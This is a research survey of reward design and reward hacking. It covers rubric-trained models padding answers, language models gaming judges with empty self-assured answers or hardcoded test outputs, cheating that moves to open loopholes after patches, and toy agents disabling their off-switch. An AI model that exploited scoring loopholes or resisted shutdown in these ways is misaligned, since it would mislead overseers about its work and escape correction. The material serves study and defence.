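Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, surveyed 24 expert practitioners and found that 92 percent had designed their latest reward by trial and error. They then tested how well a reward carries over from one training set-up to another. Their task, Hungry Thirsty, uses a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10 percent chance of becoming thirsty. The true score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which the agent isn't hungry. A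 reward assigns a number to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

Booth and colleagues allowed nine values for each number and removed the combinations that obviously rewarded the wrong behaviour, which left 5,196 rewards. They trained a simple algorithm ten times on each one, then repeated this with a different discount factor or learning rate (the size of each update). For each setting, they ranked the rewards by the agents' true score. The correlations between rankings were between 0.04 and 0.12, where 1 would be a perfect match, so a reward's rank under one setting barely predicted its rank under another. One reward produced an average total score of about 94,000 with a discount factor of 0.8 and about 13,000 with 0.99.

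The choice of algorithm mattered too. Booth and colleagues trained four algorithms on each of 107 rewards written by experts. The correlations between the algorithms' rankings of the rewards ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. In the most extreme case, one reward led to an average score of 232,055 with DDQN and 107 with A2C. Some of that gap was luck, since an extreme result picked from many tends to shrink when repeated. In 30 new runs the gap was smaller but still large, with averages of about 139,000 and 15,000.

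These experiments measured success at the task and didn't look for harmful behaviour, but a list of penalties depends on the training set-up in the same way. Suppose the delivery robot's designer had tuned the reward with an algorithm that never tried the fire alarm. The designer would have had no reason to penalise false alarms, and a hundred clean test runs wouldn't rule out a false alarm on the first day with an algorithm that explores more widely.

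### Thirty experts and a small grid

Booth and colleagues also gave 30 people an hour each to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for Hungry Thirsty. All had research experience or substantial training in reinforcement learning, and most were graduate students at US research universities. They tried about four rewards each.

Sixteen of the 30 participants submitted a reward whose best policy failed at the task for some positions of the food and water. Twenty-five of the rewards worked when the food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 worked when they were in opposite corners. A participant whose test runs happened to have them in neighbouring corners could have seen an agent succeed under a faulty reward.

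The main cause was that participants misunderstood what a reward does. Twenty-five chose reward values by asking how good each situation was in itself, and only nine mentioned that rewards add up over time. One participant reasoned that being hungry but not thirsty was better than being both hungry and thirsty, and gave it 0.3 points. The best policy under that reward was to stay at the water and keep drinking, because the agent collected 0.3 points at nearly every step and never risked getting thirsty on the way to the food.

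Many participants also fitted their reward to the algorithm they were using. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layout, 15 had tried but not submitted a reward that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. 97 percent of participants added shaping, even though every available algorithm could learn from the true score alone.

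The participants spent an hour on a toy problem, and a professional team designing a reward for a company would catch some of these errors. But the designer of a real system has to specify far more than the four numbers the participants chose, often without a true score like the one they could check their choices against.

### Rewards written by language models

Language models can now do the tuning. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* shows that they make some familiar mistakes on small grid tasks. In one task, the agent had to find a key, open a door and reach a goal. A generated reward gave 0.02 points for every step forward, and the agent learned to walk in circles, reaching the goal only about 5 percent of the time.

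*When LLM Reward Design Fails* then added an automatic check for agents that earn a lot of reward but rarely succeed, and sent the results of short test runs back to the language model. On the key-and-door task, average success rose from 58 to 98 percent, although the benefit was less clear when the first attempt had equally detailed instructions. On a task with lava to avoid, success was 54 percent with the revised rewards, lower than the 64 percent with no added reward. A more important limitation for safety is that the check compares reward with task success, so it would not flag an agent that succeeds by doing something harmful.

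*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) gives an example of such an agent. It compared several systems in which a language model writes a reward, a policy trains on it, and the language model revises the reward based on the results. In one simulated task, a robot had to scratch an itch on a patient's arm. A policy scored well on the benchmark's standard reward even though it pressed on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons at one point, roughly the weight of 300 kg and enough to cause severe pain.

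The same work includes simulated humanoid robots that had to walk or crawl. Nine of 67 trained policies earned more than 75 percent of the standard reward, and the two researchers who rated them judged all nine unnatural. Hand-written policies that hopped backwards or rocked in place scored about as well. With only two raters, the study is very small, and an unnatural gait isn't necessarily dangerous. But the force on the patient's arm doesn't depend on ratings.

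Many of these systems use the benchmark's score to choose between rewards, so they can't correct for what that score leaves out. Others ask a model to watch the robot and judge it, but excessive force is hard to see on video. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) uses such judgements instead of a score because a good score may be no easier to design than the reward itself. In *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025), a language model creates both the reward and the measures used to evaluate it. If the model overlooks a danger when writing the reward, it could easily leave that danger out of the measures too.

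### Rubrics

For open-ended questions, where no program can check the answer, developers increasingly use a rubric, a written list of criteria that a judge applies to each answer. The judge marks each criterion k as met (sₖ = 1) or not (sₖ = 0), and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

R = Σ wₖsₖ / Σ wₖ

A rubric for a question about a medicine might give weight 5 to naming the main side effects, 3 to advising the reader to see a doctor, and 2 to making no false claims about the dose. An answer that meets the first and last criteria scores 0.7. Adding a sentence about seeing a doctor would raise the score to 1. Adding a false claim about diet would not change the score, because no criterion covers it.

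Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied what a model does with such omissions. They trained a small language model on about 12,500 medical questions, each with its own rubric. The judge was a fairly strong model that agreed with a panel of three leading models on 92 percent of criteria. After training, the panel compared the model's answers with those it gave before. When the panel used the rubrics, it preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of questions. When it judged overall quality without them, it preferred the original model on 78.4 percent. It also rated the answers from 1 to 7:

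| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Only completeness improved, and the rubrics mostly rewarded completeness. About 90 percent of their weight was for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting, and less than 9 percent was for avoiding a fault. Answers nearly tripled in length, and the number of false claims rose along with the total number of claims. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that merits are easier to list than faults. An expert can write down the facts that a good answer should contain, but not every way an answer can be misleading, padded or subtly wrong.

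Listing a fault didn't always help either. After training, the model's compliance with explicit prohibitions, such as not inventing eligibility rules, fell from 59 to 53 percent. Those prohibitions carried only 5 percent of the weight, so a model could gain more by adding material than it lost by breaking them. The CARLA reward had a more extreme version of the same weakness.

With a better judge, overall quality on medical questions still fell, but by less than half as much as with a weaker one. The evidence about causes is only correlational, because Mahmoud and colleagues did not train a model on rubrics that gave more weight to faults. They also ran each set-up only once. The ratings without rubrics also came from language models, which were told to look hard for false claims. The training did raise the model's score on HealthBench, a separate medical test with rubrics written by doctors,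 from 0.21 to 0.32.

Later work changes how training uses the criteria. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly leaves some of them out during training, which makes it harder for a model to cater to the judge's preferences. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) groups them into dimensions and requires an answer to satisfy the criteria in a dimension together, so extra material can't make up for a fault as easily. Either method might make the prohibition on false dosage claims more effective, but training still wouldn't penalise the false claim about diet until somebody wrote a criterion that covered it.

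## What happens when a loophole is closed and training continues

A designer who notices that a rubric ignores false claims about diet can add a criterion for them and continue training. In 2026, several research groups tested what models do after such a fix. They mostly used loopholes they already knew about, so they could close one and see how the cheating changed.

### Which loophole a model exploits first

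Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried to predict this before training began. They trained a small language model on maths problems with whole-number answers, and the only reward was a judge's verdict after comparing each answer with the correct one. Some judges of this kind accept empty answers, such as a stray symbol, an opening phrase with no working after it, or a bare assurance that the answer is right. Lyu and colleagues studied 14 types of empty answer, which they call patterns.

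Training can reinforce a pattern only if the model sometimes produces it and the judge sometimes accepts it. They combined these two factors in a quantity called exposure:

exposure = N × p × FPR

N is the number of answers the model writes at each training step, here 256. The propensity p is the share of the starting model's answers that follow the pattern. FPR, the false-positive rate, is the share of problems on which the judge wrongly accepts the pattern. Exposure is therefore the expected number of rewarded answers of that type per step at the start of training.

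One run had two main patterns. In the first, the model claimed to have analysed the problem expertly and declared its answer correct. This pattern made up 2.13 percent of answers and the judge accepted it on 61 percent of problems, for an exposure of 256 × 0.0213 × 0.61, or about 3.3. In the second, the model promised a proof but never gave one. The judge accepted this on 90 percent of problems, but it made up only 0.59 percent of answers, for an exposure of about 1.4. The model began exploiting the first pattern at step 60, even though the second fooled the judge more often.

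Only 19 of the original model's 174,760 answers fell into any of the 14 types of pattern, so Lyu and colleagues planted the patterns in the examples on which they fine-tuned the model before reinforcement learning. Each pattern replaced 0.3, 1.2 or 4 percent of the examples, and they rotated these amounts across three starting models. The model's habits differed between these models while the judge's blind spots stayed the same, so the researchers could separate the effects of the two.

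They then ran 36 main experiments of 300 steps each, using seven judges. They counted a pattern as exploited once the share of wrong answers that followed it and fooled the judge had risen by at least 5 percentage points in two consecutive tests. This happened in 12 runs.

| Measure taken before training | Runs in which it picked out the first exploited pattern |
|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 |
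| False-positive rate alone | 6 of 12 |
| Propensity alone | 2 of 12 |

In five of the 12 runs, the winning pattern was neither the one the model produced most often nor the one the judge accepted most often. Exposure also predicted fairly well when exploitation would start. With twice the exposure, it started after roughly half as many steps.

All 12 cases occurred on hard problems, possibly because GRPO scores each answer relative to the others in its group. In a group of eight where the judge accepts a share q of the answers, each accepted answer receives an advantage of √(7(1 − q)/(8q)). The judges accepted about a fifth of answers on hard problems and about 64 percent on easy ones, which gives advantages of about 1.9 and 0.7. An empty answer that the judge wrongly accepts therefore influences training much more when honest answers usually fail.

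### Blocking one pattern

After recording their predictions, Lyu and colleagues repeated four of the runs with a rule that always rejected one pattern. In two runs, they blocked the pattern that the judge accepted most often. The model exploited a different pattern, the same one it had exploited without the block. A designer who audits a judge and fixes only its most obvious flaw could easily get this result, because the model may have been about to exploit another flaw.

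In the other two runs, the researchers blocked the pattern the model had exploited before. The model exploited a different one after a delay of 10 steps in one run and 20 in the other. One of the new patterns had the next highest exposure, as predicted, but the other ranked only third.

The comparison within groups explains the failed prediction. In that run, the judge accepted the pattern with the highest exposure 30 percent of the time, but it accepted 26 percent of the starting model's answers overall. The pattern did hardly better than an average answer, so training would reinforce it only weakly. The judge accepted the eventual winner 61 percent of the time. A refined score that subtracts the average acceptance rate ranked this winner second instead of third.

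The block caught every instance of the pattern it targeted, so leaks in the rule do not explain why exploitation continued. But the experiments covered only four runs, each trained from the start with the rule in place. A model that has already learned to cheat may respond differently to a patch.

Planting the patterns also made it likely that another loophole would be available. In the main experiments, the planted answers replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, and three comparison runs without them showed no exploitation in 300 steps. Six later runs with only two patterns, making up 3 to 3.8 percent of the examples, again matched the predictions. The results are therefore good evidence about which loophole gets exploited when several are available, but weak evidence about how often a new one is available. One judge, built to check answers, accepted each pattern on at most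 0.4 percent of problems, and no model exploited it.

### Closing loopholes halfway through training

In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) closed loopholes midway through training and did not plant any examples of cheating. They rewarded a 14-billion-parameter model for the share of tests its programs passed. The tests had three known weaknesses. By about step 180, about 40 percent of the model's programs passed these tests while failing almost all of a complete set. The researchers then copied the model and continued training each copy with a different reward.

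For three of the copies, they blocked two of the three loopholes. The cheating moved to the open loophole without decreasing. Sixty steps later, between 49 and 61 percent of the programs cheated through it, and it accounted for 85 to 91 percent of all cheating.

Beigi and colleagues trained another copy of the model on the complete tests. Cheating fell from 40 to 6 percent within 20 steps and later to 3 percent, which is strong evidence that a reward without the gap can correct a model that has learned to cheat. But when they restored the flawed tests after 80 steps, cheating returned to 25 percent within 22 steps, whereas it had taken 164 steps to reach that level the first time.

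The researchers also questioned the model about a fixed set of cheating programs. For about 73 percent of these, it could identify the program as wrong, predict that it would pass weak tests and explain why. This figure hardly changed while the model was training on the complete tests and rarely cheating. Training had made cheating rare but left the model able to do it, which may be why the cheating returned so quickly.

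Cheating also increased with model size. A model with 1.5 billion parameters ended up cheating on 8 percent of problems, compared with 48 percent at 7 billion and 65 percent at 14 billion. The model in Lyu and colleagues' experiments also had 1.5 billion parameters, so a larger one might find such loopholes without planted examples.

Other evidence on patches is more encouraging. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tested finished models on tasks that involve using software tools. A set of changes, including better protection of the evaluation and tighter limits on file access, cut the rate of exploits from 6.5 to 0.8 percent. The models completed about 83 percent of tasks with or without the changes. However, they did no further training in the protected environment, so they had no chance to learn a way round the protections.

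*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) added a learned correction to each flawed reward, then trained new policies on the corrected reward for longer than the repair had taken. The extra training improved results in a simulated pandemic but worsened them in a glucose-monitoring task. A repair can therefore work for the amount of training used to develop it and fail later. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) found in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* that retraining a reward model on the faults they had discovered did not prevent reward hacking.

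### Rules that gain a patch for every loophole

These experiments closed a few loopholes at most. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) kept patching loopholes throughout training. Their test environment, SocioHack, contains 72 simulated rule systems in areas such as finance, healthcare and immigration. Thirty-two reconstruct real regulations as they stood before a known loophole was closed. Another 20 contain loopholes the researchers planted, and the last 20 move those loopholes to invented worlds.

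Training on each rule system goes through the following loop:

1. The model reads the rules, the patches so far and the points on offer, and writes six plans for getting a high score. The prompt doesn't ask it to look for loopholes.
2. A second language model, the simulator, decides which actions from a fixed list each plan involves. It works out the consequences by fixed rules and adds up the points. The model in training never sees the list of actions or those rules.
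3. The model receives a reward for each plan, and training adjusts it.
4. A language model writes a patch for each loophole that succeeded. The patch joins the prompt for all later rounds.

A plan that breaks a patch, or is too garbled to use, gets a reward of 0. Any other plan gets

reward = η + q

where η (eta) is 1 if the plan beats the best score so far and 0.5 if it doesn't. The other term, q, runs from 0 to 1 and gives the plan's rank among the valid plans in its round. A record-breaking plan at the top of its round earns 2, and a valid plan at the bottom that sets no record earns 0.5. The model therefore gains most by finding something that no patch forbids and that scores higher than everything before it.

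The main experiment ran for ten rounds, or 60 plans per rule system. For the 32 historical systems, Liu and colleagues measured recall, the share of real later amendments whose loophole the model found at least once. They also measured precision, the share of collected strategies that matched a real amendment. They compared reinforcement learning with three methods that used the same number of plans but did not train the model.

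| Method | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| All plans in one batch, with no new patches | 53.75% | 84.34% |
| Repeated prompting with a growing list of patches | 42.81% | 79.32% |
| Evolutionary search, combining and altering plans | 53.44% | 78.73% |
| Reinforcement learning with a growing list of patches | 61.25% | 90.85% |

The model could find more than half of the loopholes before any training (first row). Many are well documented, so descriptions of them may have been in its pretraining data. The second and fourth rows give the fairest comparison, because both methods used patches in every round and only one trained the model. Training raised recall by about 18 points. Training had no such advantage on the other rule systems. Evolutionary search did slightly better than training on the planted loopholes, and the single batch did clearly better on the fictional ones, with 60.6 percent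 against 52.1.

Recall can also be too high for a broad plan. In a system about airline tickets, one short plan that combined advice on routes, luggage, booking times and loyalty accounts matched nine of the ten real amendments by itself.

### Larger penalties

The scoring rules in SocioHack already included penalties. In the social media system, for example, a post earned 20 points for reaching its audience, but lost 10 if it was removed and 100 if the account was suspended. Liu and colleagues multiplied all such penalties by a factor λ ranging from 0 to 20, which raised the suspension penalty to as much as 2,000 points. Larger penalties delayed the first successful loophole, but recall stayed largely flat, and even at λ = 20 the model found most of the historical loopholes.

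One would expect this if a good loophole avoids the penalised outcomes. The flat recall at λ = 0, where there are no penalties, also suggests that the original penalties had not been preventing much.

But the experiment is a weaker test of large penalties than the values of λ suggest, because the reward depends only on how plans rank. Suppose one plan gains 120 points and gets the account suspended, while a safer plan gains 15. At λ = 1 the risky plan scores 20 and ranks higher. It ranks lower at both λ = 5, where it scores −380, and λ = 20, where it scores −1,880. These last two cases produce the same reward, whereas an ordinary penalised reward would be 1,500 points lower at λ = 20. Even a plan at the bottom of the ranking earns 0.5 as long as it breaks no patch.

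Recall is also a poor measure of whether a penalty works. It gives the same weight to a loophole the model keeps using as to one it finds once and abandons. A penalty could make a harmful plan much rarer without changing recall. The sweep therefore shows that penalties did not stop the model from discovering loopholes, but it doesn't show how often the trained model would use them.

### A hundred rounds of patching

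Liu and colleagues extended training from 10 to 100 rounds on five historical rule systems.

| Rule system | Loopholes found | Patches at the end | Round with the best score | Plans that passed in the last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government purchasing | 46 | 42 | 50 | 0% |
| Airline tickets | 65 | 54 | 0 | 17% |
| Basketball salary cap | 12 | 12 | 36 | 0% |
| Drug patents | 64 | 58 | 12 | 0% |
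| Credit cards | 32 | 32 | 1 | 0% |

The total number of loopholes kept rising, although most systems reached their best scores early. Later plans often scored lower but reused an earlier plan's mechanism, worded to sound more compliant. In the drug patent and credit card systems, the plans changed to fit the wording of the patches, but the underlying exploit stayed the same. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the patches, many of which banned the visible form of a loophole but not its mechanism, much like the ban on breaking white vases.

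The last column supports a more favourable view of patching. By the end, no plans were passing in four of the five systems, and the best scores had come much earlier. Dozens of patches had evidently made loopholes harder to exploit, although the model was still searching for them. However, one round is a small sample, and these figures don't show whether honest plans still did well under so many rules.

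Language models did most of the measuring, so Liu and colleagues checked them against people. The model that matched plans to real amendments agreed with the human verdict on 93 of 100 pairs. The two people who labelled each pair agreed with each other on only 83, which shows how much judgement the task needs. Both reviewers accepted the simulator's interpretation of the actions in 52 of 64 plans.

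The model may also have learned to produce plans that the simulator tends to score highly instead of finding real gaps in the rules. The researchers showed the model pairs of plans and asked which would score higher. It was right 53.7 percent of the time, hardly better than chance. This only partly eases the concern, because training can favour plans that suit the simulator's scoring even if the model can't predict the scores when asked. A gap in a simplified simulation also may not exist in the real institution, where an official could refuse.

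### Legal loopholes and reward loopholes

Liu and colleagues argue that regulations are built much like reward functions. Both set measurable outcomes, thresholds and exceptions, and both leave part of their purpose unstated. Lawmakers, like designers, often close a loophole only after someone has exploited it.

The best example in SocioHack is the US law on generic drugs. The law once let a drug company repeatedly delay a cheaper copy of its product by 30 months. In 2003 Congress limited this to a single delay. Companies also paid rivals to postpone their cheaper versions, and in 2013 the Supreme Court decided that such deals could break competition law. In SocioHack, the first patch to this system stopped the repeated delays, and the next ones restricted the payments. Later patches limited companies' ability to extend protection through slightly altered products. Bills in Congress would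 also restrict this, but no law had done so by 2026.

The order is striking, but it comes from one rule system, and Liu and colleagues call it only a tendency. The model's training data may well have included accounts of these reforms and of the proposals to extend them.

The 2013 decision also shows a difference between laws and rewards. No federal statute specifically banned the payments, but the court applied a general standard on competition to a practice that lawmakers had not listed. Courts can do this because they can consider what a law is for. An ordinary penalised reward has no way to apply a general standard to behaviour its designers did not list. A language model acting as judge could do so during training, but it would also fail to recognise some bad behaviour.

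Exploiting a loophole is also riskier and much slower for a company than for a model in training. A company has to pay lawyers and may lose its case or its reputation, and ten years passed between the two drug reforms. A model in SocioHack tries six plans in a round and loses only some reward when a plan fails, so it avoids many of the pressures that discourage people from using every loophole they find.

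People may also disagree about whether a legal loophole is harmful. A traveller who saves money with an oddly routed ticket may think it fair, while the airline considers it abuse. A later amendment shows that somebody with the power to change the rule objected. With a loophole in a reward, the true reward determines in principle whether exploiting it is harmful, even if nobody has written the true reward down.

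Liu and colleagues suggest running this kind of search on a draft law to find gaps before it takes effect, with human experts checking the results. A designer could test a draft list of penalties the same way.

### The best-scoring alternative or the most familiar one

If the argument about the nearest unblocked strategy is right, an agent will move to the highest-scoring behaviour left after a block. The exposure experiments suggest that it will first move to a behaviour it already tends to produce. The delivery robot example shows how both can hold. Suppose that in 1,000 trips the robot drives over the cables 50 times, for 90 points each, and makes people jump aside once, for 96. On the other trips it slows down near people, for 70. Compared with slowing down, driving over the cables earns 50 × 20 = 1,000 extra points in total, and making people jump aside earns 26. Training will therefore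 reinforce driving over the cables first, even though making people jump aside scores higher per trip.

Once the robot drives over the cables nearly every time, its normal score is 90 points. Making people jump aside earns 6 points more, so training can still favour that behaviour as long as the robot keeps trying it. If the robot has stopped trying it, it will keep driving over the cables.

In six runs by Lyu and colleagues, a second pattern took hold after the first, and in every case the judge accepted the second more often. In another run, the pattern that the judge accepted more often had already disappeared from the model's answers, and the first pattern persisted. Exposure describes the start of training well, but the score matters more later, among the behaviours that the model still produces.

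A rewarded behaviour that is rare at first can still become common, though it may take longer. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes small experiments in which the company secretly rewarded a model for using a particular word in stories about an ancient forest. "Midnight" appeared in 1.56 percent of stories at first and in half of them after 18 training steps. "Tuesday" rose from 0.16 percent to 47.7 percent after 100 steps and was still rising.

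How soon a model exploits a flaw also depends on whether the behaviour it rewards tends to appear in good answers. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave a judge one known bias at a time. On an instruction-following task, the model took 116 steps to exploit a preference for certain words, which appeared slightly more often in successful answers than in failed ones. It took 478 steps to exploit a preference for self-praise, which appeared more often in failed answers. In two of eight settings, the model did not exploit the bias during the experiment.

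In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) found from 325 training runs on programming problems that the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of attempts per problem also affected how soon half of a model's programs cheated. A model that cheated more often before training did not necessarily reach that point sooner. They used a simulation of the training process to choose the order of the problems, which delayed that point by 96.6 percent on average compared with four simpler orderings.

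In one training environment, the model could earn full reward by passing a few example tests. At first, most programs that passed only these tests were ordinary failed attempts. Programs that simply contained the expected outputs were much rarer, but they came to dominate. The score alone can't explain this, because both kinds earned the same reward. The rarer behaviour may have spread because writing in the expected outputs works on almost any problem, whereas a faulty program that happens to pass one set of examples may not help on the next.

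A patch can also change how much reward honest behaviour earns. Prime Intellect ran another experiment with a hidden reward for the word "silver", then added an open rule against any word containing the letter v. The new rule excluded "silver", but the model used the word even more readily. So many common words contain a v that the official task had become much harder, and the hidden reward was now the easier way to improve. The new rule had lowered the score of the best safe policy, which helps determine whether an incomplete list is enough.

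Measuring exposure again after each patch could warn a designer about the next likely loophole. Lyu and colleagues could do this because they had detectors for 14 known patterns. But a designer can't measure the exposure of a pattern that nobody has thought to look for, even if the model produces it often.

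## Penalising side effects in general and doubting the written reward

A designer can't write a specific penalty for a behaviour that nobody has foreseen, but many unforeseen harms are hard to put right. A penalty for all such harms would cover a smashed vase, a deleted file and a ruined heater without naming them. Between 2017 and 2022, researchers proposed several general remedies. Some penalised the agent for side effects, which are changes to the world that the task does not require and the reward does not mention. Others had the agent treat the written reward as uncertain, or had people supply the missing penalties. Researchers tested almost all of these remedies on simulated agents in small worlds, so the results are now mostly of historical interest, but several groups returned to the subject in 2026 with language models.

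### Relative reachability

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, proposed comparing the current state s with a baseline state s′, which represents how things would be without the agent's interference. The agent receives

r(s,a) − λ·d(s; s′)

where d measures how far the two states differ. Their measure is the average loss in the agent's ability to reach other states:

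d(s; s′) = (1/n) Σ max(reach(s′, x) − reach(s, x), 0)

The sum runs over all n states x of the world. In the simplest version, reach(s, x) is 1 if the agent could eventually get from s to x and 0 otherwise. In the discounted version, it also shrinks with the number of steps needed. The maximum with 0 ensures that only losses of reachability count.

Suppose a robot can stand in 10 places in a room with one vase, which is either intact or broken. That makes 20 states. While the vase is intact, the robot can reach all 20, because it can still break the vase. Once the vase is broken, the robot can reach only the 10 states with a broken vase, so d = 10/20 = 0.5.

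Now suppose the robot earns 10 points for reaching the door and loses 1 point per step. The direct route takes 4 steps and breaks the vase, and it scores 6. A detour takes 6 steps and scores 4. If the side-effect penalty for the breakage is applied once, the direct route's score falls to 6 − 0.5λ. The detour then scores higher when λ exceeds 4, even though nobody wrote a specific penalty for breaking vases.

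Krakovna and colleagues did not want to forbid all irreversible actions, because some tasks require them, as making an omelette requires breaking eggs. If an omelette earns 50 points and breaking the egg also gives d = 0.5, the robot will make the omelette for any λ below 100. But breaking the egg and breaking the vase carry the same penalty and differ only in how much reward the robot gains from them. The robot would be just as willing to take a harmful shortcut that carried the same penalty and earned 50 extra points.

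An incomplete list of penalties is enough when the best safe policy outscores every unlisted harmful one. A general penalty makes this more likely because it lowers the scores of many unlisted harmful policies. But it doesn't help with harms that leave no lasting trace. After the delivery robot's false fire alarm, everyone returns and the building is unchanged, so the simplest version of the measure would give d = 0 and the robot would keep setting off alarms.

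An older measure depends only on whether the agent can return to the baseline state, so it gives the same maximum penalty for breaking one vase or a hundred. In one test, an agent had to push a box out of its way, and every possible push was irreversible. The older measure penalised a harmless push as much as one that wedged the box permanently in a corner, so the agent took the shorter route and wedged the box. Relative reachability penalised the push into the corner more, because that push put more states out of reach.

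Relative reachability still undercounts repeated damage. In a room with many vases, each breakage halves the number of states that remain reachable. After ten breakages d is already 0.999, so the eleventh adds almost nothing to the penalty. The measure also treats all states as equally important. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states people care about, but somebody would have to supply those weights or the feedback needed to learn them.

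### What to compare the world with

The choice of baseline matters as much as the measure. Krakovna and colleagues tested the obvious choice, the agent's starting state, in a small simulated sushi restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. The agent has to reach a goal square, and it can do so equally fast whether or not it knocks the sushi off the belt. Once the customer eats the sushi, the world can never return to its starting state. With this baseline and relative reachability, the agent knocked the sushi off the belt to stop the customer from eating it. An agent with no penalty usually left the sushi alone, so the penalty made the agent's behaviour worse.

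Another baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent has no reason to interfere. However, this baseline can lead an agent to undo its own good work. In a second test, the agent earned 50 points for lifting a vase off a belt before it fell off the end and broke. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so a rescued vase is a lasting difference from the baseline, and under several versions of the penalty the agent loses points for it at every step.

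Suppose the penalty for the difference is 1 point per step and 17 steps remain after the rescue. Leaving the vase safe earns 50 − 17 = 33 points. Putting it back on the belt, where it breaks 4 steps later, earns 50 − 4 = 46. The agents in the experiment collected the reward and then put the vase back.

The third option, the stepwise inaction baseline, is the state that would have resulted if the agent had skipped only its latest action. The agent is then penalised once for each change, when it makes it, and gains nothing by reversing a rescue. To catch delayed harm, such as a vase falling off a belt some time after the agent puts it there, the algorithm simulates the future from both the actual state and the baseline state, with the agent doing nothing, and compares the two. An agent penalised using relative reachability with this baseline avoided wedging the box, taking the sushi and putting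 the vase back.

| Baseline | What it compares the current state with | Fault it can cause |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the agent began | Preventing changes made by other people or by nature |
| Inaction | The world if the agent had never acted | Undoing a good deed after collecting the reward |
| Stepwise inaction | The world if the agent had skipped its last action | Ignoring harm that doing nothing would also cause |

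The last fault appears when doing nothing is dangerous. If an agent is driving along a winding road, doing nothing leads to a crash, and the penalty for spilling coffee in the car disappears when the spill is compared with that crash. As Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) point out in *SafeLife 1.0*, an agent that uses doing nothing as its baseline might even treat taking its hands off the wheel as the least disruptive action.

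A designer who uses relative reachability doesn't have to list harms, but does have to define "doing nothing" sensibly, provide a way to simulate it and choose the penalty weight λ. In Krakovna and colleagues' experiments, the agents had a perfect simulator. The researchers also tried eight values of λ and kept the one that did best on the true reward, which the agent never saw. A designer who has overlooked a harm can't choose λ this way, because they don't have a true reward that accounts for that harm.

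### Attainable utility preservation

Comparing every state with every other is impossible outside tiny worlds. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced states with goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), gives the agent a set of extra reward functions, which can be random. The agent doesn't pursue them. It only estimates how well it could do at each one, and pays for actions that change those estimates:

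R_AUP(s,a) = R(s,a) − λ · Σ |Qᵢ(s,a) − Qᵢ(s,∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s,∅)

Qᵢ(s,a) is the return the agent could get on extra goal i after taking action a, and ∅ means doing nothing. Suppose there are three extra goals. If the robot waits, it could earn 10, 6 and 4 on them, a total of 20. If it smashes a vase, it could earn 10, 3 and 3. The changes add up to 4, so the penalty is λ × 4/20, or 0.2λ.

Random goals work because smashing things or getting stuck makes many goals harder to achieve, probably including the one the designer failed to write down. In the box-pushing test, five random reward functions were enough to keep the agent from wedging the box.

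AUP penalises gains in ability as well as losses. This matters in a test where the agent will soon be switched off unless it disables the switch. An agent can't achieve anything once it is off, so disabling the switch greatly increases its ability to pursue almost any goal. A measure that counts only losses does not penalise this. The full version of AUP left the switch alone, while the relative reachability agent in the same comparison disabled it. A simpler version of AUP, which looked only one step ahead, also disabled the switch, because the benefit came later. A drawback of counting gains is that the agent is also penalised for improving things.

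Full AUP avoided the side effect in all five of Turner and colleagues' small worlds, while relative reachability avoided it in three. Turner and colleagues attributed the difference mainly to AUP's stepwise baseline and to its counting gains as well as losses, and they expected relative reachability to do as well with the same design choices.

The weight λ again determines whether the agent completes its task. Reaching the goal earned 1 point and ended the episode, after which the agent could earn nothing on the extra goals, so finishing meant losing the full λ. When λ was above 1, this loss outweighed the point for reaching the goal, and the agents never finished.

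### SafeLife

These worlds had a few dozen states and one possible side effect each. Wainwright and Eckersley built SafeLife as a harder test. It is a large grid based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbours are alive. The agent earns points for building patterns in marked squares or for removing red cells. Green patterns, which represent everything the designer forgot to mention, lie in between. The reward ignores them, but a careless step can make them collapse or spread.

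Wainwright and Eckersley tried a very simple penalty of λ for every cell that differs from its starting condition. They scored agents on 100 fixed levels per task. In the table, both scores are fractions of each level's maximum, except that the figures for finding the exit are the share of levels completed.

| Task | λ | Task performance | Damage to green patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | 0 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
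| Build patterns | 1 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| Build patterns | 2 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| Remove red cells | 0 | 0.76 | 0.27 |
| Remove red cells | 1 | 0.70 | 0.19 |
| Remove red cells | 2 | 0.53 | 0.10 |
| Find the exit | 0 | 64% | 0.62 |
| Find the exit | 0.1 | 6.7% | 0.65 |

On the first two tasks, where the world is static, the agents gave up some performance for some safety. On the third, where parts of the world keep changing, even a small penalty almost stopped the agents from finding the exit and did not protect the green patterns at all.

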